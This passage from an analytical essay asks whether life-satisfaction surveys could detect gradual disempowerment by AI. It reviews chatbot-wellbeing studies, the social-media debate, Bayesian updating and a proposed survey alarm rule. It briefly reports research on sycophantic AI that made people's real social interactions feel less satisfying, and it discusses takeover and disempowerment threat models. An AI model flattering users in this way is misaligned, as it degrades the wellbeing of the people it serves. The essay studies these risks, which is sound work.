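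The Finnish result on job satisfaction comes from a single survey, so it cannot show which way the cause runs. *Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit* found a weak negative association between AI exposure at work and wellbeing among more than 8,000 employees in the European Union, but it cannot show the direction either. AI may have made these employees less satisfied, or employers may have introduced it, along with automated tracking, in jobs that were already worse.

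### Following the same people

A panel removes constant differences between people, such as a gloomy temperament. If people's answers in one year correlate at 0.6 (an assumed figure) with their answers in the other, the comparison above also needs only 800 people in each group, instead of 2,000 new ones each year. But the analyst must assume that nothing else changed in people's lives when their AI use changed, and that those who drop out are like those who stay.

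Research on loneliness gives reason to doubt the first assumption. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in four countries over 12 months. People who felt more emotionally isolated went on to use chatbots more for company, and people who used them more went on to feel more isolated. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted later chatbot use, but chatbot use did not predict later disconnection. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory. Of 2,149 participants, 979 completed all four surveys, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*.

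Dropout was worse in a panel of users of Character.AI, a platform for talking to invented characters. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users and reached only 439 of them about a year later. Heavier use at the start had no significant direct link to later wellbeing. It had a small indirect link, because heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and those who did had lower wellbeing and spent less time with other people. But the study measured later use and later wellbeing in the same survey, so unhappiness could equally have led to the heavier use.

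### Randomizing access

Random assignment solves the problem that people who choose to use AI may already differ from those who don't, because chance decides which group each person joins. The effects a study can detect still depend on what each group receives.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, assigned 981 people to nine combinations of text or voice and conversation topic for four weeks. Average loneliness decreased slightly, but everyone used a chatbot, so the decrease could have been seasonal. Heavier users ended up lonelier, but participants chose how long to talk beyond the daily minimum of five minutes, so heavier use may not have caused the difference.

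*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial with 2,028 British adults. The researchers adjusted a model's internal workings to strengthen or weaken its tendency to form a relationship with the user. After a month, the friendlier versions made no detectable difference to emotional or social health, although people felt more attached to them. People assigned to discuss emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those assigned to discuss politics. A separate group of 1,506 people talked to the AI only once, but the researchers did not assign people to the two studies at random.

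*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week trial with 1,364 participants. Some were assigned an AI that agreed with them, others were assigned a neutral one, and another group was not assigned an AI. Those with the agreeable AI rated their satisfaction with real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, but spent as much time with other people. Because both of these groups used an AI, the 0.19-point difference is an effect of the AI's manner, not of using AI.

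Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of AI use itself in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, some for 14 days and the others for one. The longer break reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations and led people to see more of others in person, but it had no significant effect on overall wellbeing. The social effects appeared even though most participants had used AI mainly for practical tasks. Some described asking friends and colleagues questions they would normally have put to ChatGPT. Two weeks after the break ended, the 14-day group also reported more autonomy, which is relevant to disempowerment, but this result was only just significant.

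Zhao and colleagues designed the trial to detect effects of 0.3 standard deviations. The effect they found on loneliness was a third of that size, so the result needs repeating. About 26% of the one-day group and 14% of the 14-day group dropped out. Participants also knew whether they had given up AI, and people who expect to feel better without it may say they do.

The table gives each study's minimum detectable effect.

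| Study | Comparison and outcome | Result | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson and colleagues | AI users and workplaces without AI; job satisfaction | No clear link | 0.12 |
| Folk and Dunn | Earlier chatbot use; later social connection | Not significant | About 0.09 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Earlier intensity of use; later wellbeing | −0.03, not significant | 0.13 |
| Fang and colleagues | Chatbot and no chatbot; loneliness | Not tested | None of any size |
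| Kirk and colleagues | Friendlier and colder AI; emotional health | 0.00, not significant | 0.07 |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Agreeable and neutral AI; social satisfaction | −0.20 | 0.21 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 14 days and one day without AI; loneliness | −0.10 | 0.13 |
| Zhao and colleagues | The same, two weeks later; wellbeing | +0.07, not significant | 0.18 |

*In standard deviations, calculated from published intervals, p-values or sample sizes. For the two panels, the figures are for one standard deviation more use. The figure for Folk and Dunn assumes a simple correlation among the 979 people who completed every survey.*

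With a standard deviation of 2.2 points, an effect of 0.18 standard deviations would be 0.40 points on the ladder, which is very large for a national average. Even the most precise trial could have missed a loss of 0.16 points. Kirk and colleagues found that a third of their participants had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year. If each such user lost 0.16 points, the national average would fall by 0.05 points.

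None of these experiments lasted more than a few weeks, and none could remove AI from the participants' surroundings. Someone who gives up ChatGPT for two weeks still has an employer, friends and a government that use AI. If colleagues have stopped helping one another because they all ask a chatbot, they won't start again because one person quits. Zhao and colleagues note that experiments that introduce people to AI will become harder to run as fewer non-users remain.

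### What happened with social media

Researchers have more than a decade of data on social media, but they still disagree about whether it caused the large fall in young people's life evaluations in some countries. The 2026 World Happiness Report presents both sides.

Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch argue that social media harms its users and that it caused much of the rise in mental illness among adolescents in many Western countries. They treat these as separate questions and cite seven kinds of evidence, including surveys, company documents, experiments in which people reduced their social media use, and natural experiments. Among girls in Western Europe, those who use social media for more than seven hours a day rate their lives almost a point lower than those who use it for less than an hour.

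The evidence on the other side comes mainly from comparing countries. Helliwell and colleagues found that young people use social media in similar ways everywhere, but their life evaluations fell sharply in only some places. In Latin America, young people use social media heavily and have high wellbeing. Use is more closely tied to low life evaluations in English-speaking countries and Western Europe, but these differences do not account for the large drops there. In Britain and Ireland, the gap in life satisfaction between girls with a weak and a strong sense of belonging at school is four times the gap between girls who use social media heavily and lightly.

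The gap between heavy and light users also looks too small to explain the fall. Even if social media caused all of the one-point gap, moving a quarter of girls from light to heavy use would lower the girls' average by only 0.25 points, while the fall among under-25s in the four English-speaking countries was 0.86 points.

But that calculation assumes that social media harms only the people who use it. In a study described in another chapter, many young people would want payment to give up Instagram or TikTok, yet would pay to have the platforms removed from their whole community. A European analysis in the same report found that internet use becomes more harmful as social media spreads among a person's peers. If non-users also lose time with friends because of the platforms, comparing them with users understates the harm. As with AI, there would then be no unaffected group to compare with,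 which makes harm from social media harder both to rule out and to prove.

Reviews of the research have not settled the matter. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski examined three prominent reports on social media and adolescent mental health and found that fewer than 1% of their sources overlapped. The World Happiness Report concludes that heavy social media use is "an important part of the explanation" in some countries, along with many other causes.

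New social media laws may provide a better test. In December 2025, Australia raised the minimum age for ten platforms from 13 to 16, and Denmark, France and Spain plan similar rules. Because a law affects whole groups of friends at once, comparing countries before and after can reveal harm to non-users that an experiment on individuals would miss. The World Poll probably reaches only about nine Australian 15-year-olds a year, which is far too few for this comparison, so researchers would need large school surveys. Governments could create a similar test for AI by introducing it into schools or public offices one district at a time, in random order, and surveying everyone in each district, including people who never use it.

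## What a flat or falling series would prove

Until a government runs such a trial, ordinary surveys will be the main evidence on whether AI is slowly making life worse. How much a falling or flat series should change someone's mind depends on how likely that result would be if AI were doing this harm, compared with how likely it would be if AI were not.

### How far one result should move a belief

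Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that AI is causing a slow decline, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The analyst can use Bayes' rule to update these odds after seeing a survey result, multiplying them by the chance of that result if AI is causing a slow decline and dividing by its chance if AI is not.

If nothing has changed, a one-sided 5% test finds no decline 95% of the time. If there is a real decline, the test misses it with a probability of 1 − power. Finding no decline therefore multiplies the odds by

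(1 − power) ÷ 0.95

With a power of 0.30, the factor is 0.74 and the 20% belief drops to about 16%. With a power of 0.90, the factor is 0.11 and the belief drops to about 3%. Ten yearly surveys of 1,000 people have a power of only about a third to detect a fall of 0.02 ladder points a year, so ten flat years would lower the analyst's belief only slightly.

A significant decline is much weaker evidence of harm from AI than the 0.05 significance level suggests, because that level allows only for chance, and real declines have many ordinary causes. If chance were the only other explanation, finding a decline would multiply the odds of harm by power ÷ 0.05. With a power of 0.90, that factor is 18, which would raise a 20% belief in harm to 82%. Helliwell and colleagues found significant falls in 30% of countries over a period mostly before chatbots. If the same share would have a fall anyway,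 and AI would cause a detectable fall in 90% of the others, the chance of a fall is 93% with harm from AI and 30% without it. The factor is then 3.1, and the belief rises to only 44%. If ordinary causes lowered scores in 70% of countries, which may be closer to the recent record of rich Western ones, the belief would rise to only 26%.

In both accounts of slow failure, people may also stay contented for years. The table shows how much this matters.

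| Assumptions | Belief after no decline | Belief after a decline |
|---|---|---|
| Power 0.30, false alarms only by chance | 16% | 60% |
| Power 0.90, false alarms only by chance | 3% | 82% |
| Power 0.90, ordinary causes lower scores in 30% of countries | 2% | 44% |
| The same, with a one-in-four chance that AI's harm affects answers in time | 16% | 28% |
| AI's harm affects answers only after the last survey | 20% | 20% |

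*Starting belief: 20%.*

Better surveys cannot solve this problem. If there is a three-in-four chance that people stay contented throughout the period, even a perfect survey that found no fall would lower the belief only to 16%.

### The dispute over testability

Barnett and colleagues accept that it would be unreasonable to demand evidence of an existing hostile superintelligence, and ask only for testable predictions about earlier systems. Some accounts of gradual decline do not meet even that demand. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, writes that the loss of human agency "would be invisible because it would be gradual" and would be irreversible by the time anyone could see it. If that were strictly true, no observation made before the loss became irreversible could count for or against the claim.

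*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic way to regain their influence, and satisfaction surveys could not confirm that loss.

Defenders reply that a theory need not have a single decisive test. In *the unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence*, a discussion of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, one commenter argues that evidence could still change people's minds about an unfalsifiable claim. But the commenter concedes that the book would have been more impressive with bold near-term predictions that came true.

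Bayes' rule supports this reply, since a result is evidence whenever it is more likely under one hypothesis than the other. By the same rule, defenders who say the theory predicts contented answers for the next ten years cannot treat a fall during those years as confirmation.

Other accounts of gradual harm do make testable predictions. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) examines the idea that people will share less knowledge publicly once AI can answer their questions. It predicts a decline where AI is accurate and people contribute mainly for practical reasons, but little or none where licensing or professional reputation keeps them involved. A decline everywhere, or no decline anywhere, would count against the theory. *Human-AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (2026) predicts that people's vocabulary will become less varied as they depend more on AI, with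 a sharp change past some critical level of dependence. Neither theory is about life evaluations, but a theory of declining wellbeing could similarly predict which groups would suffer first.

Another objection is that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out people's resistance. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticizes Kulveit and colleagues and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh for describing only feedback that makes the problem worse. He expects people to interpret what is happening to them, organize and fight back, as English textile workers did when they broke machines in 1811–1812. If he is right, a loss of influence should cause visible anger and conflict, so calm survey results would be stronger evidence that no such loss is happening.

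However, Jedlička thinks events could follow the gradual accounts for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out. He describes his framework as incomplete, and it does not predict what a survey should find by any particular date. He adds that a prediction about AI can defeat itself by provoking people to prevent it. If strict new laws had been passed, a flat series might mean that the warnings had worked, not that there had never been any danger.

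*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people will understand a gradual problem much better as it unfolds, so much of the work on it can wait. That depends on somebody noticing the problem in time, and an annual survey could take a decade or more to detect it. In the essay's attempt at the strongest version of the theory it criticizes, most people come to prefer AI systems that play down the long-term risks, and they treat warnings as attacks on their status. People could then keep giving cheerful survey answers because they were not responding to the problem.

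### Testing whether a large decline can be ruled out

Equivalence testing puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that life has not got worse. The analyst chooses the smallest decline that would matter, assumes that it has happened, and tests whether the data rule it out. When only declines matter, statisticians call this a non-inferiority test.

Suppose the smallest decline that matters is 0.03 ladder points a year. Ten yearly surveys with total noise of 0.130 points measure a slope with a standard error of 0.0143. Multiplying this by 1.86, the t value for eight degrees of freedom, gives a one-sided 95% margin of 0.027. If the measured slope is exactly flat, the data rule out any fall faster than 0.027 points a year, including one of 0.03. If the measured slope is a fall of 0.005 points a year, the limit is 0.032, so the data cannot rule out a fall of 0.03, although an ordinary test would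 find no significant decline in either case.

If life evaluations are stable, ten yearly surveys have an 80% chance of ruling out a fall of 0.039 points a year, and 20 have the same chance of ruling out a fall of 0.013. A result can be inconclusive if the data neither show a decline nor rule out an important one. A long or precise series may also show a real decline that is too small to matter.

The limit covers only random error. If the analyst thinks rescaling or nonresponse could hide a fall of up to 0.01 points a year, a real fall of 0.03 could be measured as 0.02. To rule out the real fall, the analyst must therefore be able to rule out a measured fall of 0.02.

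### A monitoring rule for the United States

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) recommend tracking the human share of each group that has the power to settle a decision, and checking whether organizations could restore human decision-making. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that time-series methods or long-term studies might detect disempowerment before its worst effects occur.

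A survey rule can complement such measures if supporters and sceptics agree on it before the data arrive. The settings below are assumptions, chosen to show how a rule would work.

| Part of the rule | Setting |
|---|---|
| Series | Average present-life rating on the ladder in Gallup's quarterly American survey, from 2027 |
| Groups | All adults; under-30s; ages 30–44; workers in the jobs most exposed to AI |
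| Decline that matters | 0.04 points a year, or 0.4 points in ten years |
| Dates of tests | Early 2032, 2035 and 2037, after five, eight and ten yearly averages |
| False-alarm rate | At most 10% across all 12 tests |
| Alarm | A measured fall of at least 0.083 points a year in 2032, 0.041 in 2035 or 0.029 in 2037 |
| Evidence against a decline | A measured fall of less than 0.020 points a year in all four groups in 2037 |

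The deadline is early enough to be useful even if entrenchment takes only 15 to 20 years, as it does in Sahoo's simulation without safeguards. With standard safeguards, it takes 25 to 35 years. These figures are not based on data, and his simulation starts only once AI more advanced than today's is allocating resources.

The thresholds assume total noise of 0.11 points in each yearly average, which combines year-level noise of 0.10 with sampling error of about 0.05 for 3,000 respondents. The analyst would estimate the noise from Gallup's record since 2008 instead of from the ten new readings, so the thresholds don't need t values.

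Repeated testing is the main reason the alarm thresholds are so high. Testing one unchanged group at the 5% level on all three dates would produce at least one false alarm about 12% of the time. With four groups that moved independently, the figure would be almost 40%. The Bonferroni correction sets the false-alarm rate for each of the 12 tests at 0.83%, so an alarm requires a fall of 2.39 standard errors. This keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 10%, even though the groups overlap and later tests reuse earlier data.

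The 2032 test could reliably detect only a fall of about 0.11 points a year or more. By 2037 the rule would have about an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 0.04 points a year in a given group. If the fall measured in 2037 were between 0.020 and 0.029 points a year, the result would be inconclusive and the surveys would have to continue. If nothing had changed, each group would have about a 95% chance of passing the test for ruling out a decline.

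An alarm would call for an investigation, because a recession could trigger it as easily as AI could. The analyst would check for changes in Gallup's method, look for matching changes in social trust and death rates, and ask whether scores fell most where AI had replaced the most human work. The agreement should also name that expected pattern in advance, or almost any pattern will seem to fit the AI explanation.

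Supporters of the slow-decline hypothesis should also state in advance how likely AI is to lower ladder scores by 2037 if the hypothesis is true. Someone who thinks the hypothesis is 20% likely and puts that chance at 60% would have to lower the 20% to about 10% if the surveys ruled out such a drop in scores. Someone who puts the chance at zero could stay at 20%, but then only direct tests of human control could show whether that estimate was justified.

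### The latest readings

The rule starts in 2027 because testing it on the figures that inspired it would count the same evidence twice. Those figures are low. The 48.0% of Americans thriving at the end of 2025 was Gallup's sixth lowest reading since 2008, and the five lower ones came during the Great Recession or at the start of the pandemic. Fox Business' *More American workers are struggling than thriving for first time* reports another low from the same quarter. Chalfant's *Fewer young Americans are ‘thriving,’ poll finds* (October 2026) reported that 44% of adults under 30 and 45% of those aged 30 to 44 were thriving, a record low for the older group.

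A simple alarm that goes off when thriving is below 50% in two consecutive readings would already have gone off. Gallup notes that this happened in late 2024 and early 2025, for the first time since spring 2020. The alarm would also have gone off in 2008 and 2020, but both times thriving was back above 50% within months. This time, thriving had fallen further by the end of 2025.

The share of Americans who expect a good life in five years fell by 9.1 percentage points between 2020 and 2025, and ordinary causes explain much of the fall. Most of it came between 2021 and 2023, a period that began before ChatGPT's release. Gallup points to inflation of 7.0% in 2021 and 6.5% in 2022. In 2025, after President Trump returned to office, optimism fell by 3.5 points overall and by 7.6 points among Democrats. If Democrats are 30% of adults, they account for about two-thirds of that year's fall. Republicans'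 optimism did not rise to offset it, though one might expect that after a change of president.

Ratings of present life, which the rule would use, have fallen less and are not at a record low. An analyst might think this whole pattern had a 50% chance of occurring if AI was causing a slow decline and a 40% chance otherwise. On those assumed figures, the evidence would raise the analyst's probability that AI was causing a slow decline from 20% to only 24%.

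The low starting point could make a later decline harder to see. If temporary troubles lowered the averages for 2027 and 2028 by 0.2 points, they would add 0.019 points a year to the slope of the fitted line. That would hide almost half of the decline the rule is meant to detect.

The General Social Survey figures look worse but are weaker evidence. The share of Americans who were "not too happy" rose from 13% in 2018 to 24% in 2021, according to NORC's *For The Media*. Between those surveys, the pandemic began and the survey moved to the web, so the rise would not count as an alarm under a rule that excludes breaks in the series.

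Well-Being in America puts generalized trust at 24.8% in 2024, only about one point lower than in 2022. This figure is also hard to compare with those from before 2021. Given the sampling error assumed earlier, the true fall since 2022 could have been about four points. The 2026 survey will add a third reading, but it could reliably detect a fall since 2022 only if trust were below about 22%.

### Which improvements help most

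The best way to improve a survey depends on whether the analyst wants to track a whole country or compare two groups within it, such as people whose jobs are more and less exposed to AI. The table shows the smallest trend that could be detected in each case.

| Design, over ten years | National average | Gap between two equal groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 new people, interviewed once a year | 0.040 | 0.051 |
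| 4,000 new people, interviewed once a year | 0.033 | 0.025 |
| 1,000 new people a year, spread over four quarters | 0.030 | 0.051 |
| 4,000 new people a year, spread over four quarters | 0.020 | 0.025 |
| A panel of the same 1,000 people every year | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| 1,000 new people a year, with an unmeasured change of method halfway | 0.081 | 0.051 |
| The same, with old and new methods compared on 1,000 people each | 0.057 | 0.051 |

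*In ladder points a year, with 80% power. Assumed: SD 2.2, design effect 1.4, year-level noise of 0.10 that affects both groups equally and lasts less than three months, and a correlation of 0.6 between a panel member's answers in any two years. The change of method shifts both groups' answers equally.*

Spreading 1,000 interviews over the year helps track the national average more than interviewing 4,000 people at once. It doesn't help track the gap between groups, because shocks that hit both groups already cancel out. Larger samples and panels help much more with measuring that gap.

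A panel of 1,000 people tracks the national average almost as well as a survey of 4,000 new people each year. But the panel needs new members each year to replace those who drop out and to include new generations, which makes it somewhat less precise.

When a survey changes its method, running the old and new methods in parallel improves detection much more per interview than enlarging the sample. The parallel run in the last row takes 2,000 interviews once and lowers the minimum detectable national trend by 0.024 points a year. Raising the yearly sample from 1,000 to 4,000 adds 30,000 interviews over the decade and lowers it by only 0.007 in a series without a break.
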